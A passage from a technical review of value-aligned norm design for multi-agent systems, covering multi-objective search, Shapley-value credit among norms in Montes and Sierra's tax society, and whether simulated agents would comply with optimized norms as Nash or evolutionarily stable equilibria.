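With two values, the first three algorithms were statistically tied and MOMBI2 mostly found dominated solutions. With five values, MOEA/DD and MOMBI2 tied on hypervolume, and MOEA/DD was clearly best on IGD+.

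A likely reason for the change is that dominance becomes less useful as the number of values grows. If two candidates had random, independent grades, one would dominate the other 50% of the time with two values but only about 6% of the time with five. Most candidates then share the top rank, so an algorithm that relies on dominance has little basis for choosing among them.

The scores for the tax norms are much less reliable. Riad and colleagues report fairness scores as high as 7, although their formula can't give more than 1, and the same error may have affected the comparison of algorithms. In a second version of the study, they report a norm system that scores 0.86 for equality and 0.80 for fairness, and conclude that it improves on Montes and Sierra's single-value results. But this system catches evaders 92% of the time, when the model allows at most 50%, and its redistribution shares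 add up to 276% instead of 100%. The other two solutions they report break the same limits. The improvement may come from breaking these limits rather than from a better search.

### Choosing from the set

Someone must still choose a solution from a Pareto set, and some of the options can be terrible. One of Riad and colleagues' solutions gives the richest fifth 99.9% of all wealth and taxes the poorest at 98%. It is in the set because the wealth of the richest was one of the five values, and no other solution scored higher on it. Requiring a minimum level of equality would exclude this solution.

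In the second version of the study, citizens vote on the solutions. Each citizen prioritises a norm at random and votes for the solution with the highest number for that norm, using their own group's number where groups differ. The solution with the most votes wins. In the five-value test, the winning solution taxed the poorest fifth at 71%, the highest rate of any group, although that group had been assigned the value of low tax. The voting rule may explain this result, because a citizen who prioritises taxation votes for the highest tax on their own group. A more useful test would let citizens vote according to their assigned values.

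Leaving the choice until after the search can help. *Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* (2011) points out that decision makers may struggle to state their preferences before seeing any feasible solutions. An elected council that has seen the front knows how much fairness it would lose for a given gain in equality, and voters can hold it responsible for the choice. The designer still has a lot of influence because they decide which values to include and how to measure them.

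The set also becomes hard to read as the number of values grows. If ten solutions are enough to show the trade-off between two values, the same level of detail for five values could take around 10,000. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways to make such sets manageable, including visualisation and searching the solutions for patterns. The practical guide describes another method, in which the user compares pairs of solutions and a statistical model estimates their preferences. Interactive methods, like the one in the 2011 paper, let the decision maker guide the search and change their mind as it proceeds. These methods suit one decision maker better than a divided public, whose members may disagree about where the search should go.

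The members' values may also change after the norms are in place. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) describe keeping norms and values aligned as an open problem, since people join and leave and their values evolve. If only the priorities change, the authority can return to a stored Pareto set and pick a different norm system. If people start to care about a new value, the authority has to score the candidates again and probably run a new search, because the first search may have discarded norm systems that would serve that value well.

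## Dividing credit for alignment among norms

A search gives one score for a whole norm system, but a designer may also want to know how much each norm contributes to that score. Montes and Sierra calculate this with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1951 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. Here the norms are the players and the alignment score is the payoff. Because the "value" in the name is unrelated to moral values, this section calls a norm's Shapley value its credit.

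### Two norms

Suppose a society scores 0 without norms, 0.2 with tax inspections alone, 0 with a fine for evasion alone, and 0.6 with both. Each norm's credit is the average amount it adds to the score when the norms are introduced one at a time, taken over every possible order.

| Order | Inspections add | The fine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections first | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fine first | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average (credit) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

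A simpler method is to remove one norm at a time from the full system and measure how much alignment falls. Removing inspections lowers it by 0.6 and removing the fine lowers it by 0.4. These losses add up to 1.0, although the two norms together raised alignment by only 0.6. The norms produce 0.4 of that gain only in combination, and this method counts that 0.4 twice.

The method has the opposite fault when norms duplicate each other, because it gives them too little credit. If a border authority has two ways of recording travellers, and the score is 0.5 with either one or both, removing one doesn't lower the score. Both would therefore appear useless, while the Shapley value gives each a credit of 0.25.

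Calculating the effect of removing a norm is still the right method for a legislature considering repealing just one. Abolishing inspections would reduce alignment by 0.6, although inspections are credited with only 0.4.

### The general formula

For a system N of n norms, the credit of norm i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [A(S ∪ {i}) − A(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of norms that does not include i. |S| is the number of norms in S, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of the norms in which exactly the norms in S come before i. With four norms, this fraction is 1/4 if S is empty or contains all three other norms, and 1/12 if S contains one or two of them. The second bracket is how much alignment norm i adds to S.

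A(S) is the score with only the norms in S in force, so the designer has to decide what it means for the other norms to be absent. A norm on a list can be left out, but a parametric norm always contains numbers that the simulator needs to run. Montes and Sierra therefore choose a baseline norm system, a setting of all the parameters that counts as having no norms. To remove a norm, they reset its parameters to their baseline numbers and leave the other norms unchanged.

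In the tax society, the baseline has tax rates of 0%, a 20% share of the fund for each fifth of the population, no chance of catching evaders and no fine. The shares can't all be zero because they must add up to 100%, but with no taxes or fines there is nothing to share out. Montes and Sierra recommend a baseline under which the society stays in its initial state in every run. VALAWAI's *Shapley Calculator*, a later software tool for computing these credits, follows the same rule.

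### What the credits add up to

The credits always sum to the gain over the baseline. To see why, take the order 1, 2, …, n. The norms' contributions are

A({1}) − A(∅), then A({1, 2}) − A({1}), and so on up to A(N) − A({1, …, n − 1})

where ∅ is the empty set, meaning that every norm is at its baseline. When these are added, each intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only A(N) − A(∅) is left. The same happens in every order, so the average total is also A(N) − A(∅).

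Game theorists call this property efficiency. In most games the empty group earns nothing, so the players' credits sum to the whole payoff. But a society without norms may have a positive or negative score. The tax society starts at 0.34 for equality and ends at 0.95, so the norms' credits sum to 0.61. For fairness it starts at -0.59 and ends at 0.93, so the credits sum to 1.52, even though no score can exceed 1.

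Montes and Sierra considered using a baseline that scores exactly 0, which would make the credits sum to the final score. They rejected this because such a baseline would have just enough regulation to make the society ethically neutral, which is harder to interpret than no change. There may also be no such baseline, or more than one.

The Shapley value has three other standard properties:

- Null norm: a norm that never changes the score, whichever other norms are in force, gets no credit.
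- Symmetry: two norms get equal credit if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each norm's credit is the sum of its credits for those two.

The Shapley value is the only rule that has all four properties. Montes and Sierra give additivity little attention, because their combined score for equality and fairness is a product. But without additivity, other rules also qualify. For example, dividing the gain equally among all the norms that aren't null satisfies the other three properties, and would give inspections and the fine 0.3 each. Requiring a norm's credit to depend only on what that norm adds to each set would also exclude this rule. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets this requirement together with efficiency and symmetry.

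### Credits in the tax society

Montes and Sierra calculated the credits for three of their optimized systems, each for the score it was meant to maximize.

| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sum of these credits | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
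| Gain over the baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

Collection earns 82% of the credit for equality, but this includes credit for what the payout does. When Montes and Sierra "remove" redistribution in the baseline, the fund still pays 20% to each fifth, which is close to the optimized shares, so removing the norm barely changes anything. They are therefore wrong to take the 82% as support for their view that most of the equalizing happens before the payout.

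Redistribution, detection and the fine share 88% of the credit for fairness almost equally. In 2021, Montes and Sierra noted that the fine had the smallest of the three shares and suggested that it mattered less. A year later they described the three as about equally relevant, which seems wiser given how close the numbers are.

We would expect nearly equal credits if the three norms depended on each other, but we would also see them if each norm independently added about 0.44, so the credits can't distinguish these cases. Removing one norm could eliminate the whole benefit in the first case but would eliminate only a third of it in the second.

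The credits for the product add up to 0.83, but Montes and Sierra report a sum of 0.88. Rounding can't explain the difference of 0.05, because rounding four numbers to two decimals changes their total by at most 0.02, and rounding the reported sum adds at most 0.005.

Sampling noise could explain the gap only if the printed credits and the printed sum came from different simulations. Even then, 0.05 would be surprisingly large, because the 2021 and 2022 versions of the work give almost identical credits for equality and fairness, with only two of the eight differing, each by 0.01. A misprint seems more likely. For example, the sum would be right if the credit for collection were 0.05, but the error could be in any of the four credits. Montes reprinted the same figures in her 2023 thesis.

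### When a norm with no credit matters

Montes and Sierra were surprised that collection got no credit for the product. A norm's credit is its average effect over the orders in which the norms can be added, so it can be zero when the norm helps in some orders and harms in others. Suppose a tax lowers the score by 0.3 when nobody catches evaders and raises it by 0.3 when detection is in force, and detection alone doesn't change the score. The tax's credit is (−0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0, yet repealing the tax while detection is in force would lose the full system's gain of 0.3.

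The same may be true of collection in the product system. If the fine is a percentage of the tax owed, which is one way to read the rules, setting the tax rates to zero also makes every fine zero. No money would move, and the society would lose the full 0.88.

This cancelling can't happen in a monotone norm system, where adding a norm to any subset of the others never lowers the score. Each of a norm's contributions is then zero or positive, so they average zero only if all of them are zero. A norm with zero credit is therefore null.

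Montes and Sierra tested all three systems by comparing each subset of norms with the same subset plus one more norm, which takes 32 comparisons for four norms. Only the equality system passed, and they concluded that its other three norms were null or nearly null.

In a monotone system, a credit "close to null" limits how much a norm can add, but the limit may be quite loose. Detection's credit of 0.07 for equality is an average in which its contribution as the last norm added has a weight of one quarter. If its other contributions were zero, detection could add as much as 0.28 to a system that already had the other three norms.

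The test is also sensitive to random noise. In at least nine of the 32 comparisons, the two systems behave identically. For example, adding a fine changes nothing in a society where nobody gets caught. If their estimated scores come from separate random runs, either system may score slightly higher. The published procedure fails a system whenever an added norm lowers the estimated score by any amount, so it could fail a monotone system by chance. Using the same random numbers for both systems, or ignoring very small differences, would avoid this.

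A better reason to believe that the fairness system isn't monotone is that collection helps fairness only when other norms keep evaders from profiting. With collection alone, evaders pay nothing and still get an equal share of the fund at every step, so they should end up richer than the taxpayers. That would lower fairness from -0.59 to about -1.

### Changing the baseline

More than one baseline satisfies the rule that the baseline must leave the society unchanged. With no taxes or fines, the fund is empty, so the redistribution shares can be anything.

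The earlier example of five taxpayers, who started with 10 to 90 coins and went through one step of the equality norms, shows how much this matters. None of them evades, so detection and the fine have no effect. Together, the two norms raise the equality score from 0.36 to 0.58.

| What happens to the fund when redistribution is "removed" | Score with collection alone | Credit for collection | Credit for redistribution |
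|---|---|---|---|
| Each fifth gets 20% | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Each fifth gets back what it paid, plus growth | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| The richest fifth gets everything | 0.08 | -0.03 | 0.25 |

The norms and the final result are the same in every row, but collection's share of the credit ranges from nearly all to negative. The second row seems closest to what people mean by not redistributing. Its division of credit is also the most sensible, since neither norm improves equality on its own.

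The total credit can also depend on the baseline. Montes and Sierra described the baseline as a lack of regulation in 2021 and as a lack of change in 2022. These are the same in their simulation, where nothing happens without norms, but in a real economy people work, trade and spend whether or not a tax code exists. Suppose equality starts at 0.34 and would fall to 0.10 without regulation, but a tax code raises it to 0.40. The code's credit is 0.06 compared with a society where nothing changes, and 0.30 compared with an unregulated one. The second comparison is more useful to a government, because it can't choose to keep the economy from changing.

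### Splitting a norm in two

Credits also depend on how the designer divides the rules into norms. In the example with two norms, inspections earned 0.4 and the fine 0.2. Suppose the designer writes inspections as two norms, one for hiring inspectors and one for giving them access to accounts, and neither works without the other. The three norms can be added in six orders. The fine adds 0.4 when it comes last, which happens in two of the six, and otherwise adds nothing, so its credit is 0.4 / 3 = 0.13. The two inspection norms get 0.23 each, or 0.47 together.

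If the designer instead splits the fine into one norm that sets the amount and another that authorises collecting it, the fine's total credit rises to 0.27 and the credit for inspections falls to 0.33, even though the law has the same effect in each version. Someone could therefore make a policy look more important by dividing it into more norms.

Montes and Sierra leave this division to the designer. Their only guideline is that parameters bound by a common constraint, such as the five redistribution shares, should belong to one norm. But no such constraint links the five tax rates, so the designer could just as well have counted them as five norms.

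One remedy is the Owen value, a variant that first divides credit among groups of players and then within each group. If both inspection norms belong to one group, the group gets 0.4 however many norms it contains. The designer still has to choose the groups, but people may find it easier to agree on broad policies than on how many clauses each policy has.

### Calculating credits for many norms

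A system of n norms has 2ⁿ subsets, so each added norm doubles the number of scores to calculate. At 500 runs of the tax society per score, four norms require 8,000 runs to score all 16 subsets, and twenty norms would require more than 500 million runs to score all 1,048,576.

Sampling makes larger systems manageable:

1. Put the norms in a random order.
2. Start from the baseline and introduce them one at a time, recording how much the score changes with each.
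3. Repeat with new random orders and average each norm's contributions.

With twenty norms, sampling 1,000 orders takes about 19,000 scores, less than 2% of the full number. If a norm's contributions have standard deviation σ, the random choice of orders causes a typical error of about σ/32 in its estimated credit, regardless of the number of norms. The designer can also use far fewer than 500 runs per score, because random errors in the scores tend to cancel when averaged over many orders.

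Aguilera and colleagues had already simulated all 64 subsets of their six norms for Barcelona, so they could calculate each norm's exact credit for the Gini index without running the model again.

### Additive scores

Most of the integer programs maximize an additive score. Each norm's credit under such a score equals the norm's own score, so calculating credits gives a designer no new information.

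If the score includes products, the Shapley value divides each product equally among the norms in it. For example, if the fine adds 0.1, inspections add 0.2 and the pair adds a further 0.6, the fine gets 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 and inspections get 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

Some constraints can complicate this division of credit. For example, a constraint may forbid a fine without inspections, so the order that introduces the fine first passes through a forbidden system. If the designer leaves that order out, inspections get only 0.2 in the original example and the fine gets 0.4, the reverse of the earlier credits. This seems wrong, since the constraint exists because the fine depends on inspections. Rules against conflicting norms don't cause this problem within a sound system, because removing norms from it can't create a conflict.

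### Objections from machine learning

Montes and Sierra compare their credits to a common use of Shapley values in machine learning, which is to divide a model's prediction among its inputs. If a model refuses someone a loan, for example, the Shapley values may attribute part of the refusal to income and part to age. This use has attracted several criticisms, some of which apply to norms.

One objection is that an input can't be missing, so the analyst has to replace it, and the explanation depends on the replacement. This is the baseline problem again. Critics also point out that replacing inputs separately can create impossible people, such as a child with thirty years of work experience, and the model's outputs for them may be meaningless. That second objection is weaker for norms, because a legislature could pass a tax that nobody enforces, and a simulator can run it, even though it's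 a bad idea. The results may still be unreliable if the designer built and checked the simulator only for more ordinary rules.

Another criticism is that Shapley values don't show people what to change. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would get the loan approved, and dividing responsibility for the refusal among the applicant's attributes may not help. Similarly, a norm's share of the credit doesn't predict the effect of repealing the norm, and it is even less useful for predicting the effect of raising a fine from 56% to 60%. For these questions, a designer should simulate the proposed change directly.

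Shapley values can also be manipulated, since a company can build a model whose Shapley values hide how the model makes decisions. Someone dividing credit among norms could mislead people in a similar way just by choosing a convenient baseline or splitting a favoured policy into several norms. A designer who publishes credits should therefore also publish the baseline and the list of norms, and check whether the ranking stays the same under reasonable changes to both.

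### Whose compliance matters

The credit given to each norm doesn't show which agents have to obey it. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), in *Robust Normative Systems*, ask what happens when some participants don't comply, perhaps by accident, as when a message isn't delivered. Related research on social laws uses power indices, originally developed to study voting, to measure how much each agent's compliance matters. The players are now the agents, and the payoff is usually 1 if the norm system achieves its purpose and 0 if it doesn't.

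Suppose a norm obliges three households to keep a shared ditch clear. The street stays dry if the household at the outlet and at least one of the other two comply. The Shapley–Shubik index applies the Shapley value to such all-or-nothing games. If the households begin complying one at a time, a household's index is the share of all possible orders in which its compliance is the one that secures a dry street. This is the outlet household in four of the six orders and each of the others in one, so their indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

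The Banzhaf index counts groups instead of orders. The other two households can form four possible groups, and the outlet household's compliance changes the outcome in three of them. For each of the other households, compliance changes the outcome in one group out of four.

This example has only one norm, which would get all the credit for keeping the street dry. That would not help an authority with one inspector decide which household to visit. Going by the power indices, the inspector would visit the household at the outlet. But these indices are calculated as if every order of households, or every group of compliers, were equally likely. If the outlet household floods first and always clears its part of the ditch, the inspector would do more good by visiting one of the others.

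## Whether agents will comply with optimized norms

Most of the methods so far take compliance as given. In the tax society, the same ten agents evade taxes regardless of the rates and fines. The power indices measure what each household's compliance would achieve, but not whether the household has any reason to comply. If agents can choose whether to comply, a norm system with a high alignment score may fail because too few of them follow it.

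### When compliance is stable

A norm is stable, in the sense most of this research uses, if following it is each agent's best response to what the others do. The usual way to make this exact is the Nash equilibrium. In the notation of *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), behaviour π* is a Nash equilibrium if

Uᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*), for every agent i and every alternative πᵢ

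Here πᵢ* is what agent i does, π₋ᵢ* is what everyone else does, and Uᵢ is agent i's payoff. To test a norm system, the designer sets π* to full compliance and checks whether any single agent would gain by disobeying.

*Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of two cars that meet at a junction. A car gets 0 if it collides, 0.7 if it stops, and 1 if it drives on safely. Suppose each car is on the left half the time and on the right half the time. If every car gives way to the right, each averages 0.85. A car that switched to always giving way would average 0.7, and one that never gave way would average 0.5, so no car gains by switching. A norm of always giving way isn't stable, because each car gets 0.7 when all of them follow it, and a car that never gives way gets 1.

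A Nash equilibrium allows ties, so agents may drift away from it at no cost to themselves. Evolutionary stability, an idea from biology, rules this out by asking whether a norm that nearly everyone follows would resist a few newcomers with a different one. Let ρ(n, m) be the average payoff of an agent who follows norm n and meets a follower of norm m. Norm n is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative m, either

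- ρ(n, n) > ρ(m, n), or
- ρ(n, n) = ρ(m, n) and ρ(n, m) > ρ(m, m).

The difference matters if the cars don't mind waiting. When stopping is worth 1, giving way to the right is still a Nash equilibrium, but a car that always gives way does just as well, so that habit can spread. When Morales and colleagues ran this case, all the cars ended up giving way to each other and stood still indefinitely.

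### Would the taxpayers pay?

Suppose an agent in the tax society cares only about the expected number of coins it loses in the current step. Its tax rate is t, the authorities catch evaders with probability q, and the fine is f.

If the fine is a share of the evaded tax, an evader expects to pay q(1 + f) times the tax. Paying honestly is cheaper only if

q(1 + f) > 1

The tax rate cancels out, so lowering taxes would not make evasion less attractive. Montes and Sierra limit q to 0.5 and f to 1, so the left side is at most 0.5 × 2 = 1, and no norm system in their family strictly deters such an agent.

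If the fine is a share of wealth, a caught evader loses a fraction t + f of its coins, where t is the tax rate and f is the fine rate, or all of them if t + f is more than 1. Under the equality norms, an agent in the middle fifth has a 44% chance of being caught and losing 87% of its wealth, so evading costs it 38% on average. The tax is only 26%, so the agent does better by paying it. The fairness norms tax the fourth fifth at 72%, but evading costs agents in that group at most 45% of their wealth on average, so they evade.

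| Norms optimized for | Expected payment if the fine is a share of the tax | Fifths deterred if the fine is a share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.71 of the tax | All five |
| Fairness | At most 0.70 of the tax | The poorest three |
| The product | At most 0.55 of the tax | The poorest only |
| The lower score | At most 0.83 of the tax | The poorest and the fourth |

On both readings, no norm system in the family can deter evasion of a tax above 50%, because the authorities catch an evader at most half the time and can't take more than everything it has. Three of the four optimized systems have tax rates above 50%.

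If all 200 agents evaded, 40 of them would be in the poorest fifth, so fairness would be 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6 under any norms. The solution that scored 0.93 would then do no better than having no norms.

Montes and Sierra don't say clearly whether their fine is a share of the evaded tax or of the evader's wealth. Their 2021 wording, "the evaded taxes plus some additional percentage", suggests a share of the tax, as do the credits they published for the fairness norms. If the fine were a share of wealth, detection and the fine would impoverish evaders even without taxes. Each catch would take 56% of an evader's coins, and the authorities would catch nearly 98% of evaders at least twice in ten steps. Adding detection to the fine would then raise fairness from -0.59 to almost 1, with or without redistribution. Each of these two contributions has a weight of 1/12 in the Shapley formula, so together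 they would give detection a credit of about 0.26. Adding detection last would give it about 0.38 more, assuming that uncaught evaders are no more likely to end up poor than they are without norms. The total of 0.64 is well above the published 0.46, and it's hard to see how adding detection to the other combinations of norms could lower fairness enough to close the gap. If the fine were a share of the tax, the first two contributions would be zero and the discrepancy would disappear. This evidence is indirect, but the code that Montes and Sierra released would settle the question.

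If the fine is a percentage of the evaded tax, the equality norms are easier to repair than the fairness norms. With detection at 50% and the fine at 100%, both within the limits, agents would be indifferent between paying and evading. Keeping detection at 44% would require a fine above 1/0.44 − 1 = 127% to make evasion costlier than paying. The fairness norms would also need much lower taxes on the upper fifths, and they rely heavily on those taxes to work.

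The calculation leaves out people's dislike of risk. Many would pay a little more to avoid a gamble, but this may not be enough to make them comply. Suppose an agent's satisfaction is the logarithm of its wealth, a common way to model dislike of risk. For the middle fifth under the equality norms, paying changes satisfaction by ln 0.74 = -0.30 and evading changes it by 0.44 × ln 0.58 = -0.24 on average, so the agent still evades. The calculation also omits guilt, reputation, habit and later steps, in which an agent's wealth determines its tax rate and payout.

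### Letting stable norms emerge

Morales and colleagues look for stable norms without knowing the payoffs in advance. Their system watches simulated cars and repeats three steps:

1. Game recognition. When cars collide, the system records the situation just before the collision as a game. It then creates a norm for each combination of roles it could forbid to drive on. For two cars, these are never giving way, giving way to the right, giving way to the left, and always giving way. A quarter of the cars receive each norm.
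2. Payoff estimation. The system averages the rewards that cars get under each combination of norms. Recent rewards count for more. In the main experiment, each reward has 80% of the weight of the next one.
3. Replication. Norms with above-average results spread, as if drivers imitated whoever was doing well.

The third step uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

F′ = F + F × (f − θ)

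F is the share of cars that follow a norm, f is the norm's fitness (roughly, the payoff a follower can expect) and θ is the average fitness. For example, suppose half the cars never give way (fitness 0.25) and half give way to the right (fitness 0.6), so the average fitness is 0.425. The share of cars that give way then rises from 50% to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.425) ≈ 59%.

The cars always obey whichever norm they hold, so compliance here means keeping a norm when others are available. The experiments used two crossing roads on a 7 × 7 grid. Over 1,000 simulations, the cars took an average of 54 rounds, of 200 time steps each, to settle on a norm system. The system found 64 games:

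| Situation | Games | Norm the cars settled on |
|---|---|---|
| One of two cars should stop | 12 | Give way to the right in 49% of cases, to the left in 51% |
| Both cars should stop | 7 | Always give way |
| A car could keep a safe distance | 40 | Stop in 90% of cases, go in 10% |
| A car is in a traffic jam | 5 | Stop |

The figures for keeping a safe distance come from the paper's text, and its table reverses them. The text is probably right, because a later experiment also found that cars chose the safest norm in up to 90% of the one-car games. Choosing a less safe norm in the remaining 10% is a reasonable risk for the cars, since the one in front doesn't always stop, but it means that stable norms did not prevent every collision. Morales and colleagues conclude that the cars always converge to norms that avoid collisions, but in the later experiment the cars avoided at most 93% of collisions,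 except when stopping was worth as much as driving on and no car moved.

Morales and colleagues also varied the reward for stopping from 0 to 1. When it was 0, the cars took 286 rounds to settle on "never give way" and avoided none of the collisions. With rewards of 0.1 to 0.3, they avoided up to 80%. A norm system can therefore be stable and still perform very badly by the designer's standards. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't produce norms for a goal the agents don't share, and plan to add sanctions.

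In a separate test of stability, they started 100 simulations with every car following one of the resulting norm systems, and in each round introduced cars following random alternatives. The original system won every time. However, the published formula for fitness has a flaw that makes this test too easy. It multiplies a norm's payoffs by the norm's own frequency as well as by the frequency of the norms it meets. Suppose 99% of cars always give way and 1% never do. The newcomers can expect a payoff of 0.99 and the rest get 0.7, so never giving way should spread. But the formula gives the newcomers a fitness of 0.02 and the others 1.39, so the newcomers die out. If the simulations used the formula as printed, almost any established norm with decent payoffs would have survived. The paper's earlier formula, for two competing strategies in biology, doesn't have this problem.

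The payoffs at the junction are enough to show that giving way to one side is stable, without these simulations.

### Designing norms that agents choose to obey

Instead of waiting for stable norms to emerge, a designer can add stability to the optimization problem:

N* = arg max A(N, V), over all N in F for which full compliance is an equilibrium

To apply this constraint, the designer has to analyse compliance as a game in which each agent decides whether to follow the norm system in view of its own goals. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge studied such games as well as robustness to disobedience.

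The three households with the shared ditch show why full compliance may not be an equilibrium. The street stays dry if the household at the outlet and at least one of the other two, B and C, clear their sections. Suppose a dry street is worth 10 coins to each household and clearing a section costs 4. If all three clear their sections, B can save 4 coins by stopping, because C's work keeps the street dry. If no household randomizes, there are three equilibria. Either the outlet household and B do the work, the outlet household and C do it, or nobody does. Nobody doing the work is stable because no household can keep the street dry alone.

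An authority with one inspector could send the inspector to a household chosen at random. Each household then has a one-in-three chance of a visit, so a fine above 12 coins makes clearing worthwhile whatever the neighbours do. Everyone complies, and together the households spend 12 coins on clearing when 8 would be enough.

If the inspector always visits the outlet household, a fine above 4 coins makes it comply, and the equilibrium in which nobody works disappears. But B and C each prefer the other to do the remaining work. If they can't agree, there is also an equilibrium in which each clears its section 60% of the time, and the street floods 16% of the time.

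In economics, mechanism design means choosing rules and sanctions so that self-interested agents produce a desired outcome. Bulling and Dastani apply it to norms in multi-agent systems and call this norm-based mechanism design. The authority starts from the outcomes it wants and what it knows about the agents' preferences, then looks for norms and sanctions under which the agents' equilibria produce those outcomes. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues similarly design an agent's environment so that the agent learns to act on several moral values while pursuing its own objective.

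The authority could also change what the norm demands. If it obliges only the outlet household and B to clear the ditch, both will comply without a fine if each expects the other to. This is unfair to B, but the norm could oblige B one week and C the next. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, study norms that change in this way. In one of their examples, a producer can serve only one of two customers at a time. A fixed rule either always excludes one customer or lets the producer neglect one forever, but under a rule that alternates between them, the producer serves both.

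Changing norms are harder to compute than fixed ones. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable changing norm system exists is EXPTIME-complete, meaning the worst cases take exponentially growing time, while the same problem for fixed norms is NP-complete. Their method also guarantees the objective only if every agent conforms, and they leave to future work norms that agents can break if they accept a penalty. Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, come closer to addressing compliance by stating the designer's objective in ATL*, a logic for reasoning about agents' strategies.

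### When agents follow their values

The games so far assume that agents want coins, speed or a dry street for themselves. In *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) replace these payoffs with values. In an alignment equilibrium, no agent can make the result fit its own values better by changing only its own behaviour. They also define Pareto optimal alignment, in which no change can make the result fit one agent's values better without making it fit another's worse.

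Their example is the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a single round with typical payoffs, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

- If both players value only their own gain, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect.
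- If both value only equality, each wants to match the other's choice. Both cooperating is an equilibrium, but so is both defecting, because payoffs of 1 and 1 are as equal as 3 and 3.
- If one player values equality and the other values gain, the second defects and the first matches it. Both cooperating would be just as equal and would give the second player more, so the equilibrium isn't Pareto optimal.

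A designer can change the last result by fining defectors 3 coins. Defecting against a cooperator then gives 2 instead of 5, and defecting against a defector gives -2. The player who values gain therefore cooperates, and the player who values equality follows, so the designer needs to change only one player's incentives.

This suggests that agents with good values can still need norms. Two people who care about equality can end up equally poor, and neither can fix this alone without creating inequality. The designer also needs to know what each agent values, which is harder to observe than what it earns. Montes addresses part of this problem in her thesis, where an agent can estimate another agent's values and use them to assess norms.

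Ajmeri and colleagues use "equilibrium" in a different sense. They say a society is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms and its members' values align. This doesn't require compliance to be anyone's best response. For example, taxpayers might all approve of a tax code even if each of them would gain by cheating.

### Whether an equilibrium is enough

Making compliance an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that agents will comply, because there may be other equilibria. Which one they reach hardly matters at the junction, where cars can give way to the left or to the right, but it could matter a great deal in the tax society. Suppose the authorities can catch at most ten evaders at each step, and each one caught must pay the tax plus a fine of 150% of it, which is more than Montes and Sierra allow. If fewer than 25 agents evade, each evader has more than a 40% chance of being caught and expects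 to pay more than the tax. If everyone evades, the chance is 5%, and each expects to pay only an eighth of the tax. Universal payment and universal evasion are therefore both equilibria. Montes and Sierra's model can't represent this because each evader's chance of being caught doesn't depend on how many others evade.

The strongest counterargument is that an authority can often choose the equilibrium by announcing it. If drivers hear that everyone must give way to the right, and expect others to obey, each has a reason to obey too. Creating that shared expectation is much of the purpose of a traffic law. An announcement is less likely to work after years of widespread tax evasion, because taxpayers have good reason to doubt that others will start paying. The authority may then need to increase inspections temporarily until the number of evaders falls below 25, after which the normal level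 would be enough.

Agents may also fail to reach any equilibrium, or take too long. In the main traffic experiment, the cars needed about 10,800 time steps, and they were crashing in the meantime. Morales and colleagues also describe a stable mixture that can arise without a norm for giving way to one side, in which some cars never give way and the others always do. They report an even split, but with a reward of 0.7 for stopping, the two groups do equally well when 30% never give way. Two such cars would then meet, and crash, in 9% of encounters. The designer may not need agents to discover the equilibrium, because the authority can start everyone on the chosen norm. The authority can then use the equilibrium condition to check whether one agent would have a reason to abandon the norm, but not whether a group would gain by abandoning it together.

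A different objection is that many people obey rules without calculating what they would gain by breaking them. They may comply out of habit, because their neighbours do, or because they accept the authority's right to make the rule. Researchers have found that tax compliance depends on social norms as well as penalties. A designer who required strict deterrence would reject tax codes that most people would obey, or add unnecessary inspections and fines.

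Game theorists can reply that these motives belong in the payoffs. Let g be the personal cost of cheating, as a share of the tax. With a fine on the evaded tax, an agent pays if

q(1 + f) + g > 1

Under the equality norms, this requires g to be above 0.29, so assuming ten evaders means assuming that 95% of agents would rather give up 29% of their tax bill than cheat. Under the product norms, g must be above 0.45. Some agents presumably have values of g between these figures and would evade only under the product norms, but the search assumed ten evaders in both cases. A better search would recalculate the number of evaders for every candidate.

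This reply makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, since almost any behaviour is an equilibrium for some value of g. The designer would have to measure g, and it may change with the norms. For example, people who see the fairness norms impoverish their honest neighbours might feel less guilty about cheating, so fewer might comply than a model with a fixed g would predict. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that keeping norms and values aligned may involve influencing people's values as well as revising the norms. Influencing values might raise g, but a government that trains its citizens to approve of its rules can no longer treat their approval as evidence that the rules are good.

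Strict deterrence is a sensible requirement for programs that trade or bid for their owners, because an owner can write a program that cheats whenever cheating is profitable. For citizens, failure to meet this requirement seems better treated as a warning. If a tax code fails to meet it, the designer should find out how much the code relies on people's willingness to pay, and whether it is likely to preserve that willingness.

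## Planners that learn the rules while agents learn to respond

Agents can fully obey a norm system and still defeat its purpose. If taxes rise, for example, people may legally work less or move income into another year. Some researchers therefore use an algorithm, called the planner, that learns which rules to set while simulated agents learn to respond to them.
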